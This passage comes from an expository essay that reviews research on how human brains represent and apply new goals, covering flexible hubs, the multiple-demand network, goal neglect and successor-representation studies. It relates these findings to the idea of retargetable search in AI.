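A second analysis of the same project's data asked how these parts might connect. In *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control* (Cole, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013), the researchers divided the brain into 264 regions belonging mostly to ten large networks. For each pair of regions they estimated how closely activity in one followed activity in the other during each of the 64 tasks. If *c*(*i*, *j*, *t*) is the strength of the connection between regions *i* and *j* during task *t*, the variability of region *i* is

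*V*(*i*) = (1/263) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> SD<sub>*t*</sub>[*c*(*i*, *j*, *t*)],

where SD<sub>*t*</sub> is the standard deviation across the tasks and the sum runs over the other 263 regions. A region scores highly if its connections change a lot from task to task.

The fronto-parietal network scored highest, at 0.40 against an average of 0.36 for the whole brain. It belongs to the multiple-demand network, the set of regions that become more active during many kinds of demanding tasks. Its connections with every other network varied across tasks, and tasks that shared more rules tended to produce more similar connections. Cole and colleagues call such regions flexible hubs because the regions seem to change which parts of the brain they work with as the task changes.

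A classifier given only these connections identified the finger rule 40% of the time and the combining rule 33% of the time. It identified the object rule 32% of the time, which was not clearly better than the 25% expected from guessing (*p* = 0.077). It identified the complete task in 5% of cases, where guessing would give 1.6%. With 15 participants and four practised tasks each, that is three correct answers out of 60, compared with about one from guessing. The variability of the connections is therefore stronger evidence for flexible hubs than the classifier's results.

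A flexible hub would provide the connection needed between the 12 skills. It fits the structural claim to the extent that one shared system receives the current task and reconfigures the rest of the brain to suit it. But a hub could link the judgement of sweetness to the right hand without searching for anything, as the courier firm's clerk does when passing a parcel from one driver to another.

### From the first trial

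Cole's classifiers pooled all the new tasks that shared a rule, so they could not show how the brain represents any single new instruction. In *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues (2019) looked for brain activity specific to individual rules as people first used them. At the start of each block, participants saw four or ten nouns with the correct response for each, such as left for "bottle". Four of the nouns then appeared repeatedly without the answers. The researchers reasoned that if a brain region represents the rule for "bottle", its activity should be more similar between two appearances of "bottle" than between "bottle" and another noun.

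In the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the outer frontal lobe, activity patterns for the same noun matched even between its first and second appearances. They could match only if both carried information about the noun, so something specific to the rule was already present on the first trial. A region that merely recognised the word or moved the finger would give the same result, so a second experiment included a condition with the same kinds of nouns and responses in which the answers stayed on the screen and nobody had to remember the rules. In this condition, the effect almost vanished from the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex but persisted in areas that handle vision and movement.

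Overall prefrontal activity fell as people repeated a new rule, but the activity pattern for the rule persisted. By the seventh and eighth repetitions, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex was working more closely with the anterior striatum, a deeper structure. Ruge and colleagues interpret this as an early stage of automation. If they are right, people start to turn a new instruction into a cached solution within a handful of trials, so experimenters have very little time to observe how people handle something new.

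### Shared parts in the monkey brain

Imaging combines the activity of many neurons, whereas Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, recorded individual neurons in two monkeys that switched between three tasks. The monkeys saw pictures whose shape ranged from a bunny to a letter T and whose colour ranged from red to green, and they answered by looking towards a corner of the screen.

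| Task | What the monkey judges | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 combines the judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1, much as SWEET–JUST ONE–RIGHT MIDDLE combines parts of other tasks.

The activity of several hundred neurons at one moment can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A subspace is a smaller set of directions in that space, and activity might distinguish red from green in one subspace and two eye movements in another. Tafazoli and colleagues trained a classifier to tell red from green during C2, and it still worked during C1, when the monkeys looked towards different corners. A classifier trained on eye movements in S1 also worked in C1. During C1, colour appeared in the shared colour subspace about 60 milliseconds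 before the response appeared in the shared response subspace. The colour signal predicted the monkey's choice between the corners used in C1, but not activity for the other pair of corners. In C2 this was reversed.

By 2011, work on monkeys had suggested that their prefrontal neurons represent each combination of rules in its own way, and that reusable parts might be particular to humans. The new recordings are evidence against this, at least for the lateral prefrontal cortex. The other regions recorded represented colour mostly in ways specific to each task, but the representation of the response was shared across tasks in every region. Artificial neural networks trained on several tasks also reuse parts.

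The monkeys had already learned all three tasks, though, so none was new to them. They weren't told which task had begun and had to infer it from rewards. In blocks of S1, their accuracy rose from 47% around the fifteenth trial to 71% around the seventy-fifth. The recordings show how a brain can assemble a task from shared parts, but not how it does so in one step from an instruction.

### What the previous task leaves behind

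People are slower and make more mistakes just after changing tasks than when they repeat one, a difference psychologists call a switch cost. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014) point out in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* that part of the difference comes from reading the signal for the new task, so not all of it reflects a change of task set.

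Giving people time to prepare reduces the slowdown from switching tasks but does not remove it. In 1995 Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell had people alternate predictably between judging letters and judging digits. The slowdown shrank as the pause before each trial lengthened to about half a second, then levelled off, and a substantial part remained even with more than a second to prepare. Participants knew which task was coming and had no reason to wait, yet they could not finish switching in advance. Researchers disagree about why. The old task set may linger and compete with the new one, or people may need to see the next stimulus before they can finish switching.

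A rule can also interfere with another task before a person has ever used it. Baptist Liefooghe, Dorit Wenke and Jan De Houwer reported in 2012 on people who read which key to press for certain letters, then did a different task with the same letters and keys before applying the rule. They responded more slowly when the rule called for the opposite key to the one the task required, even though the rule was irrelevant to that task.

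Badre attributes such interference to how brains represent tasks. A brain could give each task its own integrated representation, which would keep tasks separate but make each new one slow to learn. Or it could build tasks from shared parts, which makes new combinations quick to assemble, but tasks that use the same parts can interfere with each other. Someone who writes a text message while talking may say a word she meant to type, because both activities use the same store of words.

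Unlike a route planner, which is not affected by its last destination when it searches for a way to the next, people are influenced by the task they have just done. A new instruction therefore does not completely replace a person's previous task set. In the notation used earlier, performance *P* depends on both the current goal *g* and the previous goal, even when effort stays the same. The losses are small, usually a fraction of a second and a few more errors, and would hardly matter to someone with a day to plan an office move. They also support one part of the structural claim, because tasks that share machinery should interfere with each other, whereas the courier firm's drivers, each with his own district, would not slow one another down.

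## The brain regions recruited by every hard task, and failures to act on a known goal

The flexible hubs in Cole's experiments belong to the multiple-demand network, which is the most obvious place to look for a single shared component that takes in goals, if the mind has one. John Duncan, the Cambridge neuroscientist who named the network, has spent decades studying a failure he links to it, in which people can repeat an instruction correctly but don't follow it.

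### Comparing hard tasks with easy ones

Any task activates many parts of the brain, including the parts that see the screen and press the key. To set these aside, researchers compare a hard version of a task with an easy version and map where activity is higher in the hard one. They then do the same with quite different tasks and keep only the regions that appear on every map. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, used scans of 449 people and three comparisons:

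| Comparison | More demanding task | Less demanding task |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Judge whether each picture matches the one shown two pictures earlier | Judge whether each picture matches one fixed target |
| Reasoning | Work out how one pair of objects differs (shape, texture or both), then judge whether a second pair differs in the same way | Judge whether an object matches either of two others on a named feature |
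| Arithmetic | Solve spoken additions and subtractions | Listen to a short fable and answer a question about it |

The first two tasks used pictures and the third used sound, so a region that appeared on all three maps was unlikely to be responding to what people saw. The third comparison is less well controlled than the others because listening to a fable isn't an easier version of doing arithmetic. Assem and colleagues included it because arithmetic was already known to activate the network, so the agreement between the maps is a little less impressive.

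The exact position of a brain region differs from person to person, so the researchers divided each person's cortex separately into 360 areas, using features such as its thickness and connections. In each hemisphere, 27 areas were more active in all three comparisons. They form nine patches: four on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, one around the front of the insula (a fold beneath it), one on the frontal lobe's inner surface, two in the parietal lobe and one towards the back of the temporal lobe. The researchers call the ten areas that responded most strongly the core. Activity in these ten also rose and fell together when people were resting, even though some are far apart.

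Every area responded to every task, but the areas had modest preferences. Some near the front of the frontal lobe responded relatively more to reasoning, and some in the upper parietal lobe responded relatively more to arithmetic. These preferences were almost identical in two separate halves of the sample, so they aren't noise.

"Every hard task" is a slight exaggeration. Some studies found little activity in the network when people made very difficult visual judgements from poor images, though other studies did find activity. Assem and colleagues suggest that these tasks are hard because the images are poor, and that they require little combining of information. This explanation fits their theory of the network, but it is a guess made after the results were known.

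### Dividing a task and binding its parts

In *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain* (2010), Duncan proposed that people achieve goals by assembling a series of sub-tasks into "mental programs", and that the MD network defines and controls the parts. In the table's reasoning task, for example, suppose the top pair is a striped circle and a striped triangle, and the bottom pair is a dotted square and a dotted star. The person first finds that the top pair differs only in shape, then finds that the bottom pair also differs only in shape, and answers yes. At each step she has to apply the right operation to the right objects and ignore the rest of the display. She also has to bind the result of the first step to its role in the second, because she can't finish if she remembers "shape" but forgets which pair it described.

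Assem and colleagues argue that the network's layout suits this job. Its patches are spread across the brain, so each has different connections to the systems for vision, hearing, memory and movement. The strong links between patches would let them pool what they receive. Nobody has shown in detail how the pooling works. *Integrated Intelligence from Distributed Brain Activity*, a later review of the theory, describes the account as "still only in broad outline".

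*Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) connects the theory to search. A person choosing what to do searches a space of alternatives that grows quickly with the complexity of the task, and dividing the task shrinks the space. For example, ten decisions with five options each allow about 9.8 million sequences. If the task splits into two independent halves of five decisions, each half has 3,125 sequences, so there are only 6,250 to consider. This is one answer to Shah's worry that search takes too much computation, but it works only if the halves are independent and someone finds the split.

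### Neurons that follow the task

If a small set of regions serves tasks of every kind, its neurons can't each be tied to one kind of information. Duncan proposed that they show adaptive coding, changing what they respond to to suit the current task. In 2000, Wael Asaad, Gregor Rainer and Earl Miller reported changes of this kind in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Two of their tasks began with the same pictures. In one, the monkey had to remember the picture and later pick out its match. In the other, the picture indicated which way the monkey should look. Many neurons that responded to a picture in one task responded differently, or hardly at all, to the same picture in the other.

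A neuron may stop responding when the task changes without having been reassigned. Neurons in these regions often respond to particular combinations of features, as Assem and colleagues note. A neuron with a fixed response to "this picture, during the matching task" would stop responding when the task changed. A large population of such neurons could still serve many new tasks, since each task could draw on whichever combinations it needed.

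In people, researchers have to infer adaptive coding from patterns of activity across many neurons. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Rich and Woolgar, 2026) reviews this work. When people attend to an object, or to one of its features, the network carries more information about it, even if the image stays the same. Magnetic stimulation has shown that a part of the network in the right frontal lobe helps to strengthen the information a task needs. When people press the wrong button, the network tends to carry the wrong information.

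Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues had people press one of four buttons depending on where a shape appeared and which of two rules a colour signalled. Early on, visual areas encoded which side of the screen the shape was on. Later, the multiple-demand network encoded the shape's more precise position and the rule. Two parts of the network followed different time courses, which the researchers take as support for at least two sub-networks.

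### Damage to the network

Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but a region can be active without being necessary. Studies of patients with brain damage are a better test of whether a region is necessary. Most of these studies measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve novel problems, using puzzles such as finding the next figure in a series.

Many people have thought that language makes complex thought possible. This is hard to test in patients because language regions and multiple-demand regions lie side by side in the frontal lobe, so one injury often affects both. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), separated the two with maps from healthy volunteers, 63 for the multiple-demand system and 220 for the language system. Each map gives the proportion of volunteers who showed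 the relevant activity at each point in the brain. The researchers added up these proportions across all the points a patient's injury covered to get a weighted volume of damage for each system, so a damaged point that was active in 60% of volunteers counted as 0.6.

The researchers estimated how much fluid intelligence each of 80 patients had lost after a brain injury. They couldn't test anyone before the injury, so they predicted each patient's earlier score from age and knowledge of words, which brain damage tends to spare, using a formula derived from 33 healthy people. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had larger losses (a correlation of −0.30 between damage and change in score), while damage to the language system was almost uncorrelated with the change (0.04). On a test of how many words patients could produce beginning with F, A or S, language damage predicted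 worse results (−0.28) and multiple-demand damage did not. This reversal rules out the explanation that larger injuries simply do more harm to every ability.

A correlation of −0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients, so most of the differences in loss had other causes, including errors in the estimates. The study also left out patients with obvious language loss, so it can't by itself show that severe language loss spares reasoning. Woolgar and colleagues cite separate research on people with severe language loss who can still do many kinds of complex thinking.

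A research group in London has found a smaller critical area. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, which compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people, only patients with frontal damage did worse on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, and damage on the right did more harm than damage on the left. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, then gave two new tests to 247 patients and 81 healthy people. One tested analogies, such as whether 1, 2, 3 is more like 5, 6, 7 or 6, 5, 7. The other tested deduction. For example, if Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cara, it follows that Ann is taller than Cara. But if Ann is taller than both Beth and Cara, it doesn't follow that Beth is taller than Cara.

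Patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people on both the analogies and the deductions. Those with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage on the analogies and on the deductions where no conclusion follows, though only six of the 24 questions were of that kind. Mole and colleagues modelled which damaged areas were associated with poor scores and found the same right frontal network for analogies, deductions and Raven's matrices.

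The London studies conflict with Duncan's picture of a network that spans both hemispheres and includes the parietal lobe. They are larger, and their method is designed to separate the effect of an injury's location from the way strokes and tumours tend to spread. Woolgar and colleagues tested the network as a whole, so their data would look much the same if its right frontal part drove most of the correlation. The claim that different tasks use one shared component doesn't depend on the component's size, and damage that impairs analogy, deduction and puzzles together is close to what we would expect if these tasks share a component.

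Mole and colleagues, however, think that several separable processes support thinking about novel problems. They have preliminary evidence that a left frontal network supports "task setting", the ability to form a mental programme to guide action. If that holds up, Duncan's one system would divide into a part that sets up the task and a part that reasons within it. None of these tests required patients to plan towards a goal over many steps, as Benito had to.

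### Degrees of domain generality

A network might be called domain-general on rather weak grounds. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025) distinguish several increasingly demanding standards in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*.

1. The network responds to many kinds of task. Something as simple as effort, or watching for errors, could cause this.
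2. The network also carries specific information about each kind of task, perhaps using separate groups of neurons that happen to be neighbours.
3. The same resources within the network carry the information for different kinds of task.

A network could meet the third standard in two ways. It could represent a rule in the same abstract form across tasks, or use the same resources to represent the rule differently in each task.

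Jackson and colleagues had people apply the same two rules to sounds and images. On some trials participants heard four tones and had to find the highest, and on others they saw four lines, one after another, and had to find the shortest. The rule determined which button to press for the target's position. If the target came second, for instance, one rule required the first button and the other required the third. A spoken word or a symbol signalled which rule applied. After two training sessions, 32 people did the task in a scanner and got about 94% of trials right.

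A classifier trained on activity in the multiple-demand network correctly identified the rule in force 58.4% of the time for lines and 57.4% for tones, compared with 50% by chance. The evidence was much stronger for lines than for tones, where it only just reached the conventional threshold for evidence of an effect.

The researchers then took the 10% of scanned points that contributed most to each classification. Of these points, 33.4% were the same for lines and tones, compared with 26.9% when they shuffled the labels, so the two sets of rules drew on overlapping resources. But a classifier trained on the line rules was right 48.4% of the time on the tone rules, and one trained on the tone rules was right 51.1% of the time on the line rules. The data favoured no carry-over. The method could detect carry-over, because in the brain's movement area a classifier trained on finger presses from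 trials in one sense, sight or hearing, identified presses from trials in the other. A search of the whole brain found no region where the rules carried over reliably.

This fits poorly with the idea of a single slot for the goal. A route planner can accept an address by voice or keyboard, and the search then uses the same stored destination. In the brain, two rules with the same content seem to stay distinct if they apply to different senses. In Cole's experiments, a classifier trained to recognise a rule in practised tasks could also recognise it in new ones, but those tasks all used written words, so the rules may be reusable only within limits like these. Keeping the two versions separate could reduce interference between them, since the trials in this experiment switched at random between tones and lines.

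Jackson's result doesn't rule out an abstract code. Each scanned point averages over tens of thousands of neurons, so a shared code could exist at a finer scale. Participants also took half a second longer to respond to tones than to lines, so the two sets of measurements may reflect somewhat different stages of the task. Of the standards that Jackson and colleagues set out, the evidence is good for the first two and suggestive for shared resources, but their own test for one abstract form was negative.

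### Knowing the rule and not following it

In Duncan's letter-monitoring task, pairs of characters flash up quickly, one on the left of the screen and one on the right. The participant reads out the letters on one side and ignores any digits. Towards the end of the series, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means the participant should read from the right from then on, and a minus means the left.

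Some people keep reading from the right even though they understood and remembered the instructions. *Binet's Error*, a paper on the mechanisms of intelligence, notes that the experimenters checked strictly for both. Duncan and his colleagues devised the task for patients with frontal damage, but they found the same failure in the general population. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* describes people who can state a rule yet make no attempt to follow it, which Duncan calls goal neglect.

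Goal neglect is fairly common and closely related to fluid intelligence. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), Duncan, Schramm and colleagues taught 88 people two tasks with five rules each. Nobody could start until they had correctly answered questions about every rule. Participants had an average IQ of 103 but averaged only 56% correct. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if someone got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, which happened in 28% of cases. In 65% of those cases, the person could still describe the rule correctly at the end.

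How well people used the rules correlated 0.57 with their fluid intelligence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for four standard tests of short-term and working memory, such as repeating back a string of digits. The correlation was still 0.57 when Duncan and colleagues excluded the rules that people had failed to recall, so forgetting doesn't explain why people with lower fluid intelligence did worse.

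### The size of the instruction

Bhandari and Duncan explain that a 2008 experiment by Duncan and other colleagues points to a cause of rule neglect other than having too much to do at once. Participants saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in colour or form but not both, participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. If the shapes matched in both or neither, they had to do nothing. With a 3 in a red square and a 7 in a red circle, they should press the key on the 7's side. With a 3 and a 7 in identical red squares, they should do nothing, but people who neglected the rule often pressed the key anyway.

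Half the participants also learned a second task, adding the digits whenever no shapes surrounded them. The experimenters then told them that no such trials would appear, and none did. Both groups therefore performed the same task, with the same load at every moment. The group that had heard the longer instructions neglected the rules much more often. Duncan and his colleagues concluded that people build a "task model" from the instructions, that the model has limited capacity, and that people can neglect a rule when the model holds too many.

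Bhandari and Duncan's own experiments revised this. They gave 32 people tasks with two separate parts, such as one about vehicles and one about books. In the simplest version of the vehicles part, participants touched whichever box contained a lower-case letter, or touched the dot instead if one appeared under it. Other versions added rules about where on the screen to look. Extra rules in the vehicles part made people more likely to neglect the dot rule, but extra rules in the books part did not. Neglect depended on how much a person had to keep together as one piece, so a task that divides cleanly is easier to follow than its total length would suggest. The neglect appeared and settled over the first few trials, when people were first turning the instructions into behaviour.

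Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, tested whether these failures are linked to brain activity. The 36 people they analysed memorised either two or four pairings of a geometric figure with a picture. When a figure appeared, they watched a stream of pictures for about half a minute and pressed a key whenever the paired picture appeared. Only one pairing applied at a time. Everyone recalled all the pairings before and after the task. But with four pairings to remember, the half with lower fluid intelligence missed more targets, and their multiple-demand network responded less to the relevant pictures. The effect on behaviour was small, with error rates of only 1% to 4%.

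Biondo (2018), in a doctoral thesis on goal neglect, found that complexity during the task can also matter. The thesis compares two explanations for neglect, a faulty model of the task and a failure to notice the signal that a rule now applies. Both seem to contribute, with early neglect looking more like a faulty model and later neglect more like poor monitoring for the signal.

These experiments qualify the behavioural claim by showing a limit on how easily people can take on an arbitrary goal. Benito had time to think about his duties, but when a cross-section of adults has ten unfamiliar rules and two seconds per decision, many of the rules have no effect on what these adults do.

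These failures also bear on what it means for a mind to have a goal. Someone who keeps reading from the right after a minus sign, the cue to read from the left, still represents the rule, since she can state it. She also has the skill to follow it, since reading from the left is no harder. She lacks a connection between her knowledge of the rule and her actions. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, a review, describes one way this could happen. Control may depend on keeping a goal active enough to influence other processes, and when the goal is inactive or too weak, more automatic responses take over.

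Storing a goal would still differ from being guided by it even if, as a sceptic could say, the rule was absent from her mind during the task and came back only when the experimenter asked. This is a reason to treat finding a concept and pointing a search process at it as separate tasks in Wentworth's proposal. If engineers found a clear representation of an instruction inside a network, they would still have to show that it controls what the network does.

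### A controller or a shared resource

On one reading, the multiple-demand network is a controller that isn't tied to any particular goal. It divides whatever the person has to do into parts and directs the rest of the brain through them. Duncan compares its mental programs to the structured problem-solving of early symbolic artificial intelligence, in which programs worked towards a stated goal through smaller ones. Such a program would count as general-purpose search by Wentworth's definition. The neurons that follow the current task support this reading, as do patients' losses across different kinds of reasoning. The network is also more active when people choose their own way through a maze than when they follow a marked route.

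On the other reading, the network is a shared resource that every demanding task uses and that does no searching. It might keep the current rule active, or bind each operation to its contents, while other systems come up with the possible steps. The working memory task in the table activates the whole network but needs no plan, since the participant only has to remember the last two pictures and keep updating them. Choosing a path through a maze involves planning, but unlike following a marked route, it also involves remembering the destination.

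The network is a poor tool for finding a planner because researchers include only the areas that respond to every hard task. A region that only searched for plans would be excluded, since the working memory task wouldn't activate it. A general planner could therefore exist outside the network, or as a function of only part of it. There is also evidence for more specialised systems, such as the networks people use to reason about physical objects and tools.

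Effort is a simpler candidate for what all hard tasks have in common, and reward can change how much effort people make. But activity in the network was lower when Tschentscher's participants had four pairings to remember, particularly in those with lower fluid intelligence, and it should have been higher if it just measured the difficulty of a task. Those people may have tried a little less hard, but they still recalled every pairing and caught nearly all the targets, and activity dropped only for the pictures that mattered. This fits better with a failure to prioritize the right rule.

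There is better evidence for a shared system that receives and applies goals than for one that works out how to achieve them. This supports the "retargetable" part of Wentworth's phrase but leaves the "search" part open. One could test whether the network also plans by giving patients with damage to it a problem with several steps, while keeping the goal and all the rules in view. If the network mainly keeps instructions active, these reminders should restore much of the ability the patients had lost. If it does the planning, they should still have trouble deciding what to do first.

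## What happens when the goal changes and the world stays the same

A retargetable planner should be able to use everything it already knows to pursue a new goal. The most direct test, which psychologists call reward revaluation, is to let people learn a small environment, change what is valuable in it, and see whether they immediately act differently. Experimenters can also keep the rewards the same and change how the places connect. Comparing the two helps show how people choose, because different ways of choosing fail under different changes.

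Participants in these experiments always want to collect as much as they can, and only the places that help them do so change. The experiments therefore test subgoals, as Benito's duties do.

### Three ways to value a choice

Suppose a woman decides each Saturday whether to stay at home, which she rates 6 out of 10, or go on a trip. A bus takes her from her stop to a ferry landing. The ferry goes to an island on three Saturdays out of four, and to a headland on the fourth. She rates the island 8 and the headland 4, and gets nothing from the bus stop or the landing. The environment's four states are the bus stop, landing, island and headland.

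She could estimate the trip's value by simulating it. She imagines the bus, then the landing, then the two places the ferry might go, and gets an expected value of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. That is higher than the value of staying at home, so she goes. Researchers call this model-based choice because it needs a model of which place leads to which. The work grows quickly as a journey gets more steps and branches.

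After enough trips, she could also remember that setting out is worth about 7 and choose using that stored value. This is model-free choice, and the remembered 7 is a cached solution.

The successor representation lies between the two. For each place, she stores how often she can expect to visit every other place after starting there. The value of a state *s* is then

*V*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *M*(*s*, *s′*) *R*(*s′*),

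where *M*(*s*, *s′*) is the expected number of visits to *s′* after starting in *s*, and *R*(*s′*) is the reward there. Her *M* looks like this, counting the starting place as one visit:

| Starting from | Bus stop | Landing | Island | Headland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus stop | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Landing | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Island | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Headland | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the top row by the rewards and adding the results gives 0 + 0 + 6 + 1 = 7, without stepping through the journey. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* gives the full definition, in which a visit *t* steps ahead counts as γ<sup>*t*</sup>. Because γ is at most 1, later visits can count for less. The example sets γ to 1.

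*Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals learn about several kinds of reward, gives a short derivation of the formula. If *T* holds the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place in one step, the value of every place is

*V* = *R* + γ*TR* + γ²*T*²*R* + … = (*I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …)*R* = *MR*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. Everything about the routes is in *M* and everything about the rewards is in *R*. When the rewards change, one multiplication gives all the new values.

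Now suppose she spends a month with a friend who lives at the landing. During that time, either the island's only café closes, which lowers her rating of the island from 8 to 2, or the ferry company reverses its schedule, so that the boat goes to the headland on three Saturdays out of four. She learns about the change at the landing, without setting out from her own bus stop that month. The trip is really worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5 after the first change and 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 after the second. Either way, she should stay at home.

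| Method | Value after the café closes | Value after the schedule reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2.5 (stays at home) | 5 (stays at home) |
| Stored value | 7 (goes) | 7 (goes) |
| Successor representation | 2.5 (stays at home) | 7 (goes) |

The stored value is wrong both times because she has made no new trips from the bus stop to correct it. The successor representation still works for the café because only *R* has changed. After the schedule reverses, her month at the landing corrects the landing's row of *M*, but the bus stop's row still has the old 0.75 and 0.25. She would have to make several trips from home to correct that row.

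The successor representation would also fail if a lighthouse next to the landing, closed until now, opened and she would rate it 10. She has never visited the lighthouse, so the successor method multiplies that 10 by zero expected visits. It still values the trip at 7, although she could now walk to the lighthouse. The roads are the same, but *M* records where she used to go, which depended on what she used to want. *M* therefore contains part of her old goal, even though it looks like neutral knowledge of the area.

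### Changed rewards and changed routes in the laboratory

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested people with both kinds of change in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. In their first experiment, 58 people played games in which they watched two sequences of three pictures, each sequence ending in a payment. Once they had learned which sequence paid more, they saw only the later pictures. In some games the payments had swapped places, and in others each middle picture now led to the other's ending. Participants then rated which opening picture they preferred.

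The two swaps altered the value of the opening pictures by the same amount, so someone who simulated the sequences perfectly would have adjusted equally well to both, while someone using only stored values would have adjusted to neither. People changed their preference after both swaps, but more after the payments changed than after the links changed. They also took longer to answer after the links changed.

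A second experiment tested whether people just learn about rewards more easily than about links. It added a change like the opening of the lighthouse. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and a large new reward appeared in a room they had learned to avoid. Only a reward had changed, but the successor method cannot use that information from the starting room. Participants' odds of switching to the better first move were about twice as high after an ordinary change of reward as after this change or a change of route, with little difference between those two.

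Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine successor representations with some simulation. The successor representations explain why people adapt more easily when the reward changes, and the simulation explains why they still did far better on the other changes than a pure successor method would.

A larger study replicated part of this result and contradicted another part. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) tested 520 drinkers online, as part of research on whether addiction is a kind of habit. The clearest comparison comes from the 130 low-risk drinkers who looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment with ten states. They adapted well when rewards changed, but after a change of route they switched no more often than in a control condition where there was no reason to switch. They also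 adapted well when a reward appeared somewhere they had seldom been, which people in the castle experiment had found hard.

Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. The participants may have simulated, but learned about rewards much faster than about routes. The castle experiment was meant to rule out this possibility. Or they may have used a successor representation built from undirected movement. The game made every participant take each of the four paths once before choosing freely, and a map from those trials would include places that later turned out to be unprofitable. The second explanation fitted the choices slightly better. Participants also responded faster after changes of route (529 milliseconds) than after changes of reward (576 milliseconds), which is odd if they were simulating the new route. However, the researchers had not planned these analyses, and they say they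 cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

A mental map that someone builds while pursuing one reward is worse for finding another, whereas a map built by wandering serves many goals about equally well. How easily a person can change goals may therefore depend on how they learned the place.

In both studies people mostly coped when only the rewards changed, which is what retargeting requires. The successor formula even represents the goal separately, as the list *R*. But it only evaluates the old way of behaving under the new rewards, so it doesn't produce a plan the person has never tried. In 2021 Momchil Tomov, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman reported something similar in a familiar environment with changing rewards. The participants who learned the task seemed to reuse the courses of action they had learned for earlier rewards, picking the one that did best under the new ones.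 This works well unless the new goal needs a course of action that none of the old goals did. Shah worried that changing the goal might achieve little if all the available plans suit the old one, and that worry applies to people who choose in this way.

### The two-step task

Much of the evidence that people combine simulation with stored values comes from a task that Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). Seventeen people each made 201 pairs of choices. They first chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other character's screen 30% of the time. They then made a second choice on the screen they reached, which could win them money. The chances of winning drifted slowly throughout, while the links between characters and screens stayed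 fixed.

The informative trials are those in which a character leads to its less usual screen and the person wins. Suppose the left character usually leads to pink, but this time it led to blue and paid out. Someone relying on stored values will choose left again, because left was followed by money. Someone using the links between characters and screens will reason that blue is now more attractive and that the right character is more likely to lead there. If the win raises their estimate of blue's value by 0.10, their estimate for the right character rises by 0.07 and for the left by only 0.03.

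Daw and colleagues found signs that people used both stored values and simulation. People tended to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, but this tendency also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen. In a model that mixed the two methods, the median weights were 61% for stored values and 39% for simulation. Of the 17 participants, 14 showed a clear effect of reward and 10 showed a clear effect of the links between choices and screens.

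Later work has weakened both halves of this conclusion. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare replaced the abstract instructions with a story about causes and effects in a physical system, because their earlier participants seemed confused. They expected the story only to clear up the confusion, but it removed all evidence of stored values. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they argue that a person who simulates with a mistaken model can look like someone who mixes the two methods. For instance, a participant who wrongly thinks the links change from time to time might take the win on blue as a sign that left now leads there, and plan to reach blue by choosing left again.

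People who aren't planning can also be mistaken for planners. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that strategies without any model of the task can look model-based under certain conditions. Musial and colleagues point out that someone with a successor representation would also look like a planner, because the links stay fixed and only rewards change.

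The weights are also weak evidence of what people could do if they tried. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and it includes data from a newer version in which planning earns more reward. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, conclude that the demands of the environment guide which method people use. That would be allocation entanglement, in the terms used earlier, because people can plan and do so when it is worth the effort.

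A harder task can give a different result. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports on patients with damage low on the inner side of the frontal lobes, outside the multiple-demand network, which responds to every hard task. In a game where players try to get four pieces in a row, these patients overlooked relevant information and searched less far ahead. On the two-step task, they did not differ from the comparison groups, but there was no evidence that anyone was planning, including the healthy people. The result from the game fits the possibility that some of the machinery for planning lies outside the multiple-demand network. Together, the results are also a reason not to rely much on the two-step task.

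### Habits that persist after the reward loses its value

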